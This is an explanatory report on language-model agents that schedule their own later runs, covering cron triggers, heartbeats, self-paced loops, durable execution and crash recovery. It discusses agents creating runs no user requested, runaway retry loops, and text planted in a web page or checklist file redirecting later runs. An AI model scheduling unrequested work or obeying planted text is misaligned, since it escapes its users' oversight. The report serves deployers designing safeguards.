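# Language-Model Agents That Schedule Their Own Future Runs

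## How one session of an agent can cause a later one

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by writing requests to use tools, such as those for searching the web, editing a file or sending a message. These agents mostly start work when a person types something and stop when they have answered. In 2026, several widely used agents also have tools that set reminders, timers and recurring jobs. An agent that uses one of these tools in one conversation can cause itself to run again an hour or a week later, without anyone typing a prompt.

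A language model cannot start a later session by itself, because it keeps nothing between calls. Each call gives it a text and returns a continuation. A chat seems continuous only because ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, saves the conversation and sends it back with every new message. The runtime also carries out tool requests and tracks time. The model cannot wait ten minutes, because it isn't running between calls.

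OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* places the scheduler "inside the Gateway (not inside the model)", where the Gateway is OpenClaw's runtime. During a conversation, the model calls a tool named cron.add with a schedule and a payload, which is the text the agent will receive later. The Gateway writes both to a file on disk so that they survive a restart, and the conversation can then end. At the scheduled time, the Gateway puts the stored text into a new input and calls the model again, so the record in the file is the only connection between the two calls.

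That record is a trigger, a stored instruction to start a run at a given time or when a condition holds. A run lasts from the event that activates the agent until the agent stops. A session is one continuous stretch of work with its own conversation history, and it can contain one run or many. Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start runs in the session where the user set them up, while OpenClaw's "isolated" jobs open a new session for every run. A one-shot trigger fires once, and the runtime then deletes it. A recurring trigger fires repeatedly until someone cancels it or it expires. Many recurring triggers are cron jobs, named after the Unix scheduler. A short expression for minute, hour and date sets a cron job's timing; for example, `*/10 * * * *` means every ten minutes.

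### An agent that watches for a software release

Suppose a user asks an agent to watch for the next release of a piece of software and report when it appears. The agent sets a recurring trigger that starts a run every ten minutes to check the project's website. That makes 144 runs a day, or 1,008 a week, nearly all of which will find no new release.

The 37th check, at 15:10 on the first day, fails because the website does not respond. The agent still has its scheduling tool during that run, so it sets a one-shot trigger to try again in two minutes, and perhaps another to check that evening whether the site has recovered. Those runs may also fail and set further triggers. The user's one-sentence request on Monday, together with every trigger and run that descends from it, forms one lineage.

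What information the 37th run has from earlier runs depends on the runtime. If each check opens a fresh session, the agent has the stored prompt and nothing from the previous 36 checks, unless an earlier run saved notes somewhere. Nous Research, which makes the open-source agent Hermes, warns in *Automate Anything with Cron* that scheduled jobs have no memory of the chat that created them, so the prompt must contain everything the agent needs. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, by contrast, can use information from previous runs, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. In both cases, a person or an agent has to write the prompt on Monday, before anyone knows what the agent will find on Thursday.

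### Who writes the trigger

A person can write the prompt for a later session. A ChatGPT user can open the Scheduled page, enter an instruction and pick a time, and an OpenClaw user can add a job by typing a command. In both cases, the person has read the prompt before it runs.

A developer can also build a trigger into the product. OpenClaw has a heartbeat that wakes the agent at a fixed interval. Its default prompt, which OpenClaw describes as "intentionally broad", nudges the agent to review its inbox, calendar and queued work. In ChatGPT, connecting a financial account may create a task called Weekly finances update, and OpenAI's help page has an entry for users who wonder why they received an update they never set up. Users may not expect a built-in trigger, but its wording is usually the same for all of them, and the developer can test it before release.

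An agent can also write the trigger during a run. Such a trigger is self-created, whether or not a person asked for it. The release watcher's ten-minute check is an example, because the user asked for a result and the agent turned that request into a schedule and a prompt.

That translation leaves the agent much to decide. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells ChatGPT, "Let me know when my package is delivered," and ChatGPT schedules an hourly check of the user's Gmail, though the request mentioned neither Gmail nor how often to check. In the release example, the user did not ask for a ten-minute interval, and an agent that chose one minute would have produced 10,080 runs in the week from the same request. The agent may also decide how many times the job repeats, or set no end to it.

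The wording of a stored prompt matters at least as much as its timing. One agent might store "Check the releases page; if version 5.0 is out, tell the user and delete this job." Another might store "Keep an eye on the release and deal with any problems." Both are fair paraphrases of what the user wanted, and on Monday they would probably lead to the same behaviour. On Thursday, when the page has moved or the new version breaks the user's own code, the first prompt still permits one check and one message, while the second could lead the agent to start editing files. The later run receives the stored text as its instructions, and the text doesn't show which parts came from the user and which the agent added. OpenAI's *Automations*, a guide for users of the coding agent Codex, advises that a prompt for repeated wake-ups should describe what to do each time, how to decide whether anything is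 worth reporting, and when to stop or ask for input. This is good advice for users, and an agent that drafts the prompt itself has to follow it too.

Scheduling a run is a clerical step when the request leaves nothing open, particularly if the agent shows the user what it has stored. An agent that converts "every morning at seven" into a cron expression is doing the same work as an assistant who enters a meeting in a calendar. This is less true of the package and the release, where the request left the source, the frequency and the end date open. It is hardly true of the two-minute retry at 15:10. No user is present in that run, nobody had asked for a retry, and the agent's only evidence of what the user wants is a prompt that it wrote itself six hours earlier. Whether a person asked for a trigger is therefore a separate question from who wrote it, and products differ on both.

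### What products offered in 2026

Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Code in March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* describes a new command, /loop, that repeats a job at a fixed interval, as well as one-time reminders in plain language. An Anthropic developer gave the example of having Claude Code check error logs every few hours and propose fixes for the bugs it could repair. Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026) lists a version, released a month later, in which the agent sets its own pace.

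The user, Anthropic and Claude (the model inside Claude Code) can now each decide part of what a /loop command does, depending on what the user leaves out. If the user gives both an interval and a prompt, Claude only converts the interval into a cron expression. If the user omits the interval, Anthropic explains, Claude chooses a new delay of between one minute and one hour after each round, based on what it has just observed. The delay is short while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. Claude prints the delay and the reason for it, and can end the loop when the task is done. If the user omits the prompt, Claude Code uses a maintenance prompt written by Anthropic, which tells the agent to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request (a proposed change to the code) and then tidy up, but not to start new initiatives. When the user types only /loop, the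 user therefore starts the loop, but Anthropic's prompt sets the task and Claude chooses when each round runs.

In every method Anthropic describes, a scheduled task begins with a user asking in plain language or typing /loop. Once a self-paced loop is running, Claude schedules each later wake-up without another request. Anthropic's guide to these tasks contains no rule on whether Claude may schedule something no user has asked for, so a deployer who needs such a rule has to supply it.

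ChatGPT already had scheduled tasks when, on 17 June 2026, OpenAI gathered them on a new page where users can review, pause, edit and delete them. In *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, Bonifacic (2026) wrote that he had never thought to ask the chatbot to do something in the future, and suspected that many of his readers hadn't either. People may not yet be in the habit of scheduling tasks, though the feature is now ordinary. ChatGPT schedules a task when the user asks. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends doing the task once in a chat and refining the result before telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. In the same release, OpenAI retired Pulse, which had sent daily summaries without being asked, and told users who missed it to request a scheduled briefing instead. This moved one trigger from the developer to the user, although the finances update did the reverse. ChatGPT runs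 recurring tasks at most once an hour, so the release watcher would have to slow down to 168 checks a week.

OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (16 April 2026) announced that Codex could "schedule future work for itself" and resume a task over days or weeks. The user describes the job and its schedule, and Codex can draft the prompt, choose the type of automation and revise it when the scope or pace changes. Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, can also create automations. OpenAI's example is a skill for monitoring a pull request that sets up a recurring check and fixes problems raised in new review comments. A user who calls on such a skill for help with a pull request may not have had a schedule in mind.

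An unreleased Codex feature would have the agent start further work without a user asking for it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 WIRED report on code for this "Persistent mode". Its instructions tell the agent that its work does not end when it answers the user, and that it should create follow-up tasks for itself. They also tell it that the mode gives it no extra permissions, and that changes outside the user's own system need approval. OpenAI had not announced or released the feature at the time of the report, so the code is evidence only of what the company was trying.

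Among the open-source agents, OpenClaw gives the agent the most room to schedule runs that no user requested. Its cron.add call has fields for the schedule, the session and the prompt, but none for a user's request, so the call works the same way whether or not a user asked for it. OpenClaw also has a feature called "commitments", off by default, that produces unrequested follow-ups. If a user mentions a job interview tomorrow, the agent may ask afterwards how it went. After the agent replies, a separate, hidden model call with tools disabled looks for a likely follow-up, and the runtime stores a time window and a short suggested message. These follow-ups are a borderline case of "self-created" runs because the main agent takes no part in creating them, although a model still chooses the occasion and the words.

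Nous Research sets a stricter limit on its agent, Hermes. It lets Hermes run scheduled jobs but disables the tools for managing them during those runs, to prevent runaway loops. Hermes could therefore carry out the ten-minute check, but the failed 15:10 run could not schedule a retry. It would have to report the failure or leave the next attempt to the 15:20 check, which is probably good enough for watching a release.

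### The decisions a deployer faces

Anyone who wants to give an agent the release-watching job, or finds one already doing it, has to settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. What starts the next run: a fixed timer, a delay that the agent chooses, or an event such as a notice from the project itself, which could replace all 1,008 checks.
2. What the runtime saves, so that a crash on Wednesday neither ends the watch nor sends the same message twice.
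3. What stops the retries from multiplying if the website stays down.
4. How to keep a sentence planted on the release page from ending up in a stored prompt.
5. Which triggers a person must approve before they take effect.
6. When the watch expires, and how many triggers and runs it may use before then.
7. Which permissions a run carries at 5:40 on Saturday morning, if the user has lost access to the project since Monday.
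8. How anyone can list what the agent has scheduled, check it and cancel it, follow-ups included.

It is also unclear whether an agent that sets this much of its own future work is still a tool, and whether the 5:40 run, the 700th scheduled check of the week, counts as something the user started.

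## Choosing the mechanism that starts the next run

A runtime can call the model again when the model has just requested to continue, when a fixed interval has passed, when a delay chosen by the model has ended, or when a stored job comes due. These mechanisms differ in what the runtime stores, what text the agent receives at the start of the next run, and what happens if the agent fails to manage the schedule. A cron job keeps firing until it is cancelled, whereas a series that the agent must renew after every run ends at the first missed renewal. The release watcher could therefore keep running paid checks after version 5.0 is out if it doesn't cancel its cron job, or fail to tell the user about the release if it misses a renewal beforehand.

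### Continuing at once

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) described an early form of the self-continuation call, an output that requests another run of the agent. MemGPT moves information between a model's context window, the limited text it can process at once, and external storage. This often takes several tool calls in a row, for instance to page through search results, so the model can add a flag, `request_heartbeat=true`, to any tool call. The runtime then runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and immediately calls the model again. Without the flag, the runtime doesn't call the model again until an external event occurs: a user message, a notice that an upload has finished, or a regularly scheduled event.

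The same researchers went on to build Letta, an agent platform that grew out of the MemGPT code. According to Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, the server inserted a short system message acknowledging the request, so the model could see why it was running again. If a tool call failed, the server also started another run automatically so the agent could handle the error. A model that kept repeating a failing call could therefore keep the loop going without setting the flag.

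Auto-GPT, another open-source agent from 2023, normally required the user to approve each command before it continued. In continuous mode, it kept running without approval until it judged its goal complete or someone stopped the program.

Immediate continuation needs no trigger because there is no wait between calls. The next call receives the conversation so far plus the latest tool result, and the series ends when the model leaves out the flag. This suits tasks with several steps but is useless for waiting, since a release watcher that took five seconds per check would make 17,280 checks a day. Letta now labels the flag a legacy feature. Many newer runtimes have no such flag and call the model again after every tool result until it answers without requesting a tool.

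### Waking at a fixed interval

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a timer, unlike the MemGPT flag of the same name. It fires every 30 minutes by default, whether or not the agent requested it. The runtime stores the interval and the general prompt, while a text checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, lists the specific chores. At each wake-up, the Gateway sends the prompt to the agent's main session, so the agent sees its earlier conversation along with an instruction to read the file. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies HEARTBEAT_OK, and OpenClaw does not deliver a reply that contains only this marker.

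The user then sees nothing, but the model has still run. At the default interval, it runs 48 times a day, or 336 times a week, and each time it reads the prompt, the checklist and whatever conversation the runtime includes. One run can cover many chores. If the heartbeat is already on, adding "check for version 5.0" to the checklist file requires no extra runs, although the news may arrive half an hour late. Anyone who can write to that file, including an attacker, can change what the agent does next.

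A program that sends nothing when the model writes a set marker spares the user an interruption only if the model writes that marker. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source agents and agent components, without running them, and describes several ways of handling a quiet wake-up. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for AI companions, the model must write NO_ACTION to stay silent. The program pushes almost anything else to the user's phone, including "nothing to report". In pulse, another companion, the model can choose to rest, but the program saves a short note about the quiet interval and shows it to the model at later heartbeats, so quiet intervals still add to what later runs read. OpenClaw has an optional proactive job that avoids some of these problems because its code skips the run when the checklist is empty.

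When the agent finishes a chore such as the release check, it can remove that chore from the list, but the heartbeat timer keeps waking the agent until the user or operator changes the setting.

### Letting the agent choose the delay

Claude Code's self-paced loops use a tool called ScheduleWakeup. The runtime stores one pending wake-up, between one minute and one hour away. When it comes due, the runtime sends the loop's prompt into the same session, where Claude can read the results of earlier rounds. After doing the work, Claude must either set another wake-up or call ScheduleWakeup with `stop: true`, which cancels the pending one.

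A model may do neither. Anthropic handles this by waking Claude once more about 20 minutes later, so a single lapse only delays the release watcher. If Claude fails to reschedule in that round too, the loop ends. The user can also press Esc to stop a waiting loop. If the loop uses a default prompt from loop.md, the user can change the job without stopping it by editing that file, and the changes take effect in the next round.

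This mechanism is useful when the agent learns something in one run that helps it decide when to run next, for example, that a build is nearly finished. Checking the release page gives it less information for that decision. An agent that finds no news could reasonably wait an hour every time, but an overly cautious one could wait only a minute. Anthropic's guide doesn't include measurements of how well Claude chooses the wait.

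Letta's coding agent, Letta Code, has a similar tool, which Letta's *Changelog* describes as "the Wake tool for timed follow-ups". It stores a prompt that the scheduler delivers in a future turn. Feng and colleagues found that the agent's standing instructions require it to arrange a future run for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn. This rule addresses a common fault, in which a model writes "I'll let you know when it's out" but sets no trigger to start a later run. Because the rule is an instruction to the model, reading the code can't show how often the model follows it.

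### Storing a job with a tool call

An agent can set up a cron job or one-shot reminder with one tool call, and the job then fires without further action by the agent. An OpenClaw job can fire at a set time, at a fixed interval or on a schedule given by a cron expression. A newer version of OpenClaw can also fire a job once when a watched command exits, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how long the command will take.

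The job's settings determine what the agent sees when it wakes. If the job runs in an isolated session, the agent receives the stored prompt with a label giving the job's name and number. If the job is a reminder for the main session, the runtime adds the stored text to that session as an event. The event doesn't include the heartbeat's checklist, so the text of a reminder that depends on HEARTBEAT.md has to mention that file.

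Other products follow the same pattern. Docker's *Scheduler Tool* describes a scheduler that only hands the stored instruction back to the agent and runs no commands itself. Dust's *wake ups* describes workplace agents that create their own wake-ups when a user asks, for instance to check whether an awaited answer has arrived.

A schedule of "every ten minutes" is also inexact. Claude Code looks for due jobs every second but runs them only between the user's turns, so a job that comes due while Claude is busy waits. Anthropic also shifts run times so that thousands of sessions don't call its servers at the same moment. An evenly spaced recurring job starts late by a constant amount, up to half its interval and never more than 30 minutes. A ten-minute release check might therefore run at 14:04, 14:14 and 14:24. The delay hardly matters for a release check, but it could matter for a reminder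 to join a call. A one-shot job set for the hour or half hour may run up to 90 seconds early, but one set for three minutes past the hour does not shift.

An unattended run can also fail by stopping too soon, as when an agent answers "on it" and ends its turn without reporting a result. If an isolated run returns only an interim message like this and no subagent (a helper agent that it started) is still working on the answer, OpenClaw prompts it once more for the actual result.

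A one-shot job normally ends after it fires, while a recurring job continues until someone deletes it or it expires. Claude can delete jobs with the CronDelete tool. OpenClaw can allow an isolated run to see and remove only its own job. That is enough for the release watcher, which needs to report version 5.0 once and then cancel itself.

| Mechanism | Timing | Context carried over | Cost when nothing happens | Who can end the series |
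|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate self-continuation (MemGPT) | At once | The whole current conversation | One model call per step, with no pause | The agent, by leaving out the flag; the user, by stopping the program |
| Fixed heartbeat (OpenClaw) | Every 30 minutes by default | Main conversation and checklist | One model call per wake-up, with the reply hidden | The user or operator; the agent can only clear its checklist |
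| Delay chosen by the agent (Claude Code) | One minute to one hour after each round | The whole session | One model call per wake-up | The agent, by stopping or by twice failing to reschedule; the user |
| Recurring cron job | Fixed schedule, sometimes shifted by minutes | Stored prompt, with or without an old conversation | One model call per interval, or none if the job is a script | The user; the agent, if it has a delete tool; an expiry date |
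| One-shot reminder | One chosen time | Stored prompt, with or without an old conversation | Nothing before it fires, then one run | It normally ends by firing; the user or agent can cancel it first |

### Resuming the old conversation or starting fresh

A run that resumes the old conversation has access to the user's messages and the results of earlier checks. The 15:20 release check could report an outage instead of an isolated error because the conversation would include the 15:10 result showing that the website was down. A fresh run would have only the result of a single failed check.

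Letta Code starts a new conversation for every scheduled run unless the user chooses otherwise. Letta's *Schedules* explains that this keeps recurring tasks from filling the agent's context window and cluttering the user's main chat. An agent can still tie a job to the current conversation. Letta's example is a reminder, due in 45 minutes, to check test results before releasing new code. The reminder makes more sense in the chat where the release is being discussed.

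Letta's first reason can be put in numbers. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. Suppose each release check adds 500 tokens to the conversation and the runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model every time. At the *n*th check, the model rereads 500 × (*n* − 1) tokens from earlier checks. Over the week's 1,008 checks, it rereads 500 × 1,008 × 1,007 ÷ 2, or about 254 million tokens, although the checks added only 504,000. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, but the cache may expire before the next check. Claude Code starts a job scheduled every five minutes 15 seconds early so that each run begins before a five-minute cache expires. A job scheduled every ten minutes would miss that cache every time.

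In practice the window would fill first. A 200,000-token window would be full after 400 checks, on the third day. Runtimes deal with this by discarding or summarising old messages. In Packer and colleagues' MemGPT, the runtime warned the model when the window was about 70 per cent full, so that the model could save important information. When the window was full, the runtime removed a batch of messages, half the window's worth in their example, and replaced them with a summary. A summary may omit an important detail, such as the user's remark that only the stable release matters and not the test versions.

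Starting each run in a fresh session avoids that slow loss, but from the first run the agent lacks anything the prompt leaves out. For example, an OpenClaw job doesn't infer which language to reply in, so a user who always writes in Chinese may get reports in English unless the stored prompt specifies Chinese. A recurring check usually works best with a fresh session and a small saved record. The release watcher's record needs to include the version it last reported and perhaps how many checks in a row have failed, but not the text of 400 checks that found nothing.

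### Who keeps the schedule

A coding agent that registers its own loop often keeps the timer inside the same program as its session. If the program closes or hangs, the timer stops too. Andy Anderson of IBM Research maintains KubeStellar Console, an open-source dashboard for managing groups of servers, with extensive help from coding agents. In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), he describes how he at first relied on the agents' own loops, cron registrations and scheduled wake-ups to keep them working around the clock. Permission prompts appeared at night with nobody there to answer them. Rate limits killed sessions, context windows filled up and pushed out the agents' instructions, and some loops stopped firing. He writes that he would wake up to find every agent had been idle for hours.

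His answer was Hive, which uses standard Linux tools to manage the schedule. An operating system timer starts a small program called the governor every five minutes. The governor counts the open issues and proposed code changes, determines which agents are due, and has a work order typed into each one's session. The agent reads its policy file, does the work and returns to its prompt to wait. If its process crashes, the operating system restarts it, and a separate health check every 20 minutes kills and restarts stalled agents.

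The governor also adapts the pace without a model choosing it. It starts the problem-scanning agent every 10 minutes when more than 20 items are waiting, and every 30 minutes when two or fewer are. Claude's self-chosen delays adjust the pace too, but the governor's rule is a line in a configuration file that anyone can read beforehand. The rule works because a backlog is easy to count. A governor could not as easily detect from a developer's post that a release is probably only hours away.

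Anderson says the move to supervisor-driven runs eliminated the silent stops. This is one maintainer's account, written when Hive had been in production for about a week, and it gives no count of the stops before or after the change. He introduced several specialised agents and a shared record of their work at the same time as the new scheduling, so the first week's results (at least 36 issues closed and no production incidents) can't show what the scheduling contributed.

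Anderson's diagnosis is still plausible, because a dead process can't wake itself, however good the model is. But several of the failures he lists, such as a permission prompt at 3 a.m., would also affect an agent that a supervisor wakes. In that case, Hive's advantage is a separate program that detects when the agent goes silent and responds. Hive can also run in a mode where the agent registers its own cron job and the supervisor only keeps the session alive, which Anderson considers suitable for single agents and batch jobs. A deployer can therefore let the agent schedule its own runs, as long as something outside the agent raises an alarm when an expected run doesn't happen.

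### Whether the later run needs a model

Most of the release watcher's 1,008 checks only fetch a page and compare a version number. This requires no judgement, so either a model or a few lines of ordinary code can do it.

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the code from the agent's own first run. A model carries out a periodic task once while the paper's LOOP Skill Engine records every tool call with its inputs and results. The engine accepts the recording for replay only if it contains at least one step that writes a file, no edits to existing text, and no result with an error word in it. It then replaces the parts that will change, such as the date or the output of an earlier step, with placeholders. On later runs, it fills in current values and repeats the steps in the same order without calling a model.

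The paper claims token savings of 93 to 99.98 per cent, depending on how often the task runs. All the figures in its cost table follow from two constants: an ordinary run always uses 500 tokens, and a recorded task uses 1,050 tokens once and none afterwards. For *N* runs, the saving is therefore 1 − 1,050 ÷ (500 × *N*). A daily task runs 30 times a month and saves 93 per cent; a task that runs every five minutes runs 8,640 times and saves 99.98 per cent. The release watcher would save 99.8 per cent over its week. The arithmetic is correct, but the saving reflects only how seldom the engine calls a model. Any method that called a model only once would save about as much. The formula also leaves out the actual token use of an ordinary run, which can be far above 500 for an agent with a long prompt and many tools.

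The other evidence is narrower than the title's "99% success" suggests. Wang and colleagues timed one three-step weather task, which took 7.82 seconds on average with a model and 0.90 seconds as a replay. They also replayed one recorded skill 100 times, and it used the same tools in the same order each time. This shows that the replay is consistent, but a faulty recording would be too. The paper reports no separate measurement of how often tasks succeeded.

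It offers a probability argument instead. If a model gets each run right with probability *p*, it gets *K* independent runs all right with probability *p*^*K*. At 99 per cent per run, the chance that all 1,008 checks in a week are right is about 1 in 25,000. With a recording, the model has to be right only once, so the chance of a perfect week is 99 per cent and the chance that every check is wrong is 1 per cent. The expected share of correct runs is *p* either way, but replay concentrates the errors in a few series where every run is wrong, unless the engine's checks or a person reviewing the recording catch the bad ones first. Human review is the better argument for the method, since a person can check one recording but not 1,008 separate runs.

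The engine has two limits that matter for the release watcher. It can't yet follow a condition such as "if version 5.0 is out, tell the user". It could add the page's contents to a log every ten minutes, but the user would have to read the log. It also doesn't check whether the results still make sense. If the page moved on Thursday and the old address returned a notice instead, the replay would keep saving the notice. If a step failed with an error, the engine would log it and repeat the same recording at the next interval, without calling the model to find out what had changed.

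A scheduled script is a simpler way to leave the model out, and it can contain conditions. According to Nous Research, Hermes has a "no-agent mode" that runs a script on a schedule and sends the user its output word for word. OpenClaw can run a script in place of an agent turn and send its output to a chat, or send nothing if the script prints only NO_REPLY. Creating such a job requires administrator rights because the script runs outside the approval rules that apply to the agent's commands.

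### Setting up the release watch

If the project can send a notice when it publishes a release, the watcher needs no schedule. Hermes can start a job, and OpenClaw can start a fresh agent run, when an outside service calls a web address.

If no notice is available, a scheduled script fits best. Every ten minutes it fetches the page, extracts the version number and compares it with the last one it saved. If the number is unchanged, the script sends nothing. If the page doesn't load, as at 15:10, the script exits with an error, the scheduler records the failure, and the 15:20 check tries again. When version 5.0 appears, the script can send the message itself if the user only wants to be told about the release.

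A model becomes useful when the user also wants to know how the release affects their own code. The script can then call OpenClaw's web address for starting agent runs, which opens a fresh session with a prompt naming the project, the new version and the question to answer. This reduces the week's model runs from 1,008 to one. A page redesign could stop the script from finding a version number, which it should treat as an error and not as "no change". A daily model run to check that the script still reads the page correctly would add only seven runs a week.

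A self-paced loop in Claude Code would be quicker to set up, since the user only has to type a sentence. It makes sense when the release is expected within hours and the session is already open. Over a week, it would work only if the session kept running and Claude renewed the loop after every check that found no release.

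## Making a scheduled run survive crashes, restarts and long waits

The release watcher has to keep working for a week. In that time the machine may reboot, the agent's software may update or the process may crash. Whether the watch continues depends on where the runtime stores the timer and what it records about unfinished work.

A timer that a program keeps in memory stops when the program does. Statifier's *How to make a delayed send outlive the process*, a guide to a software library, warns that a crash or a new deployment silently drops the waiting message. This rarely matters when the delay is a few seconds, but after a three-day delay nothing is left to report the loss.

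OpenClaw saves the trigger to disk, so it survives a crash or restart. Hermes does the same, according to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. Hermes writes each change to a temporary file and then renames that file, so a crash partway through can't leave a half-written job list. Every 60 seconds, its scheduler compares the saved times with the clock and starts any jobs that are due.

A saved trigger is enough for a single release check, because if the check crashes, the next one can start over without losing anything useful. A run with several steps also needs a record of which steps are finished. Suppose version 5.0 appears on Thursday. The agent reads the release notes, asks the model whether the change affects the user's code, emails the user, waits three days for a reply and then opens a task in the team's tracker. If the machine crashes after the email, the agent can tell from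 the saved trigger that the run was due, but not how far it got.

### Recording each step and replaying the log

Durable execution means running a program so that its progress is saved and it can resume after a crash or a long wait. A durable execution engine keeps a log, outside the process, of every completed step and its result. After a crash, the engine runs the program again from the first line, but uses the logged results instead of repeating completed steps. The log also records when each wait ends, so no process has to stay running until then. Restate, which makes one such engine, gives the example of a service that fails eight hours into a 12-hour sleep and, once restarted, sleeps for only four more.

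Temporal, a widely used engine of this kind, splits a program into a workflow, the code that decides what happens next, and activities, the steps that touch the outside world. Temporal counts calls to a language model as activities. Thursday's run would survive a crash as follows:

1. The workflow starts, and Temporal records its input, which names the project and version 5.0.
2. An activity fetches the release notes, and Temporal records their text.
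3. A second activity sends the notes to the model. The model answers that version 5.0 removes a function the user's code calls, and that the user should be warned. Temporal records the answer.
4. The worker, the process running the workflow, dies before it can start the email activity. Temporal waits ten seconds by default, records a timeout and offers the work to another worker.
5. The new worker runs the workflow from the beginning. At the fetch it receives the saved notes, and at the model call it receives the saved answer. It contacts neither the website nor the model provider.
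6. The log has no entry for the email, so the worker sends it for real. It then starts a three-day timer, which the Temporal server keeps.

Without the saved answer, the new worker would have to call the model again, and the same prompt can produce a different answer. This time the model might answer that the release needs no action. Temporal (2025) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that books flights to Whistler, crashes before finding a hotel, starts over and books flights to Japan.

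Replay works only if the workflow code follows the same path whenever it receives the same recorded results. Code that reads the clock or draws a random number outside a recorded step could take a different branch during replay. The model's output can be unpredictable, provided each call is a recorded step. Replay also preserves mistakes, so if the model misread the release notes, every restart reuses that misreading.

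The size of each step also affects how much work a runtime repeats after a failure. If an activity does three things and the third fails, Temporal repeats all three. A runtime that records an agent's whole turn as one step would repeat every tool call in that turn after a crash. Recording each tool call separately avoids this but makes the log longer.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a similar engine, called "durable functions", at its re:Invent conference in 2025. It is part of Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs on demand. According to AWS's *Basic concepts*, a single invocation can last at most 15 minutes, while the whole execution can last up to a year but stops after 24 hours by default. AWS doesn't charge for running time during waits, but waits count towards the execution's time limit. With the default limit, Thursday's run would time out on Friday, two days before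 the user's deadline to reply. AWS also deletes the log 14 days after an execution ends, unless the developer chooses another period of up to 90 days.

### How Cloudflare wakes a scheduled agent

Cloudflare, a hosting company, has a simpler scheduler for agents on its platform. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes a function, `schedule()`, that takes a time, a function to run and that function's input. The time can be given as a delay, a date, a cron expression or a fixed interval as short as one second. Cloudflare stores the task in a table in SQLite, a small database, and sets an alarm that wakes the agent when the task is due.

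If a program calls `schedule()` again with the same cron expression, function and input, Cloudflare returns the existing task, so the program can set up its schedule every time it starts without creating duplicates. This works less well for an agent that writes its own prompts. "Check for version 5.0" and "Check whether version 5.0 is out" are different inputs, so an agent that rewords its request after a restart would presumably end up with two tasks. Cron tasks can also overlap. If a check scheduled every ten minutes hung for 15 minutes, a second check would start before the first finished. Cloudflare prevents this for interval tasks.

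Think, Cloudflare's agent framework, runs recurring tasks as a chain of one-shot triggers. According to Cloudflare's *Scheduled tasks*, it stores only the next occurrence and schedules the following one after each run, even if that run has failed and used up its retries. Ordinary code schedules each new run in Think, whereas in Claude Code's similar self-paced loop the model has to do it and may fail to. For jobs with several steps, long waits or human approval, Cloudflare recommends that the scheduled task start a workflow.

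### Preventing a second payment

The script from the release watch has to do two things when it finds version 5.0: message the user and save "5.0" as the last version it reported. If it sends the message first and crashes before saving, the next check finds 5.0 again and sends a second message. If it saves first and crashes before sending, the user never hears about the release. A crash can happen between the two steps in either order, because the message goes to another company's server and the record goes to a local disk.

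Sending before saving gives at-least-once delivery, while the reverse order gives at-most-once delivery. At-least-once is better for a release notice, because a duplicate is a small nuisance and a missing notice defeats the purpose of the watch.

Retrying a payment is riskier. Suppose the user has also authorised the agent to buy a $200 upgrade licence when version 5.0 comes out. The worker calls the payment service and the charge goes through, but the worker crashes before it can report success. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this case. Because the log has no record of a completed payment, Temporal retries the activity, and the user may pay twice.

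An idempotency key, a unique identifier that the program sends with the request, prevents the second charge. If the payment service has already handled a request with that key, it ignores the new one. This works only if every attempt sends the same key, so AWS's *Idempotency and retries* tells developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, where replay returns the original. A key generated outside a step would change on replay, and the service would treat the retry as a new purchase. Temporal suggests combining the workflow's run ID with the activity's ID, both of which stay the same across retries.

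Keys of this kind stop the engine from repeating a payment, but the agent can still decide to pay again. Suppose Thursday's run buys the licence, and on Friday another run in a fresh session finds no licence file and buys one too. The runs have different IDs and therefore different keys, so the service charges for both. If a purchase should happen only once in the whole lineage, the runtime can build the key from facts that stay the same between runs, such as the user, the product and the version number.

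Some services, including many that send text messages, accept no such key. For these, AWS offers an at-most-once setting. The engine waits until a start marker is saved before it runs the step, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of running the step again. The setting applies to each attempt separately, so the developer must also switch off retries. AWS says the combination makes the step run "exactly once", which is too strong. If a crash comes after the marker is saved but before the step does its work, the step never runs. The error doesn't show whether this happened, so someone has to find out whether the step ran.

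### Holding an interrupted job for a person

Hermes applies this caution to whole runs. It records each attempt in a database before the work begins and later marks it completed, failed or unknown. An attempt becomes unknown if its process has died or has shown no progress for at least two hours. Hermes never reruns an unknown attempt automatically. It holds the attempt for the operator, who can check what the agent did before starting the job by hand. If Hermes saved the final result before the crash, it delivers that result without running the agent again.

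Hermes treats messages the same way. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* explains that if the process dies while sending one, Hermes records the outcome as unknown and does not retry.

Nous Research is less clear about what happens to the job's later runs. It writes in one passage of its user guide that an interrupted execution stays paused for operator review and that Hermes doesn't resume paused jobs automatically, but in another that the next scheduled run fires normally. After a crash, the release watcher would miss only one check if the next run fires, but it may stop checking until somebody notices if the job stays paused. A deployer can find out which happens by killing a test run and waiting ten minutes.

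Hermes reruns a recurring job when it can confirm that the failed run had no effects. If the network was down and the run failed before its first model call, Hermes tries again after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. It does not start a job when a full disk prevents it from recording the run, because it might otherwise repeat that run once the disk has space again.

Operator review is a good default for a job that spends money or writes to people, since Hermes can't determine whether the interrupted agent had already done so. A release check doesn't need that much caution, because reading a page twice does no harm. An engine that logs each step can resume many interrupted runs without review, but if a run crashes during a payment, the log won't show whether the payment went through.

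### Runs that never started

If the machine is off for six hours on Wednesday night, the release watcher misses 36 checks. When the machine comes back, the scheduler can skip them all, run one late check or run all 36.
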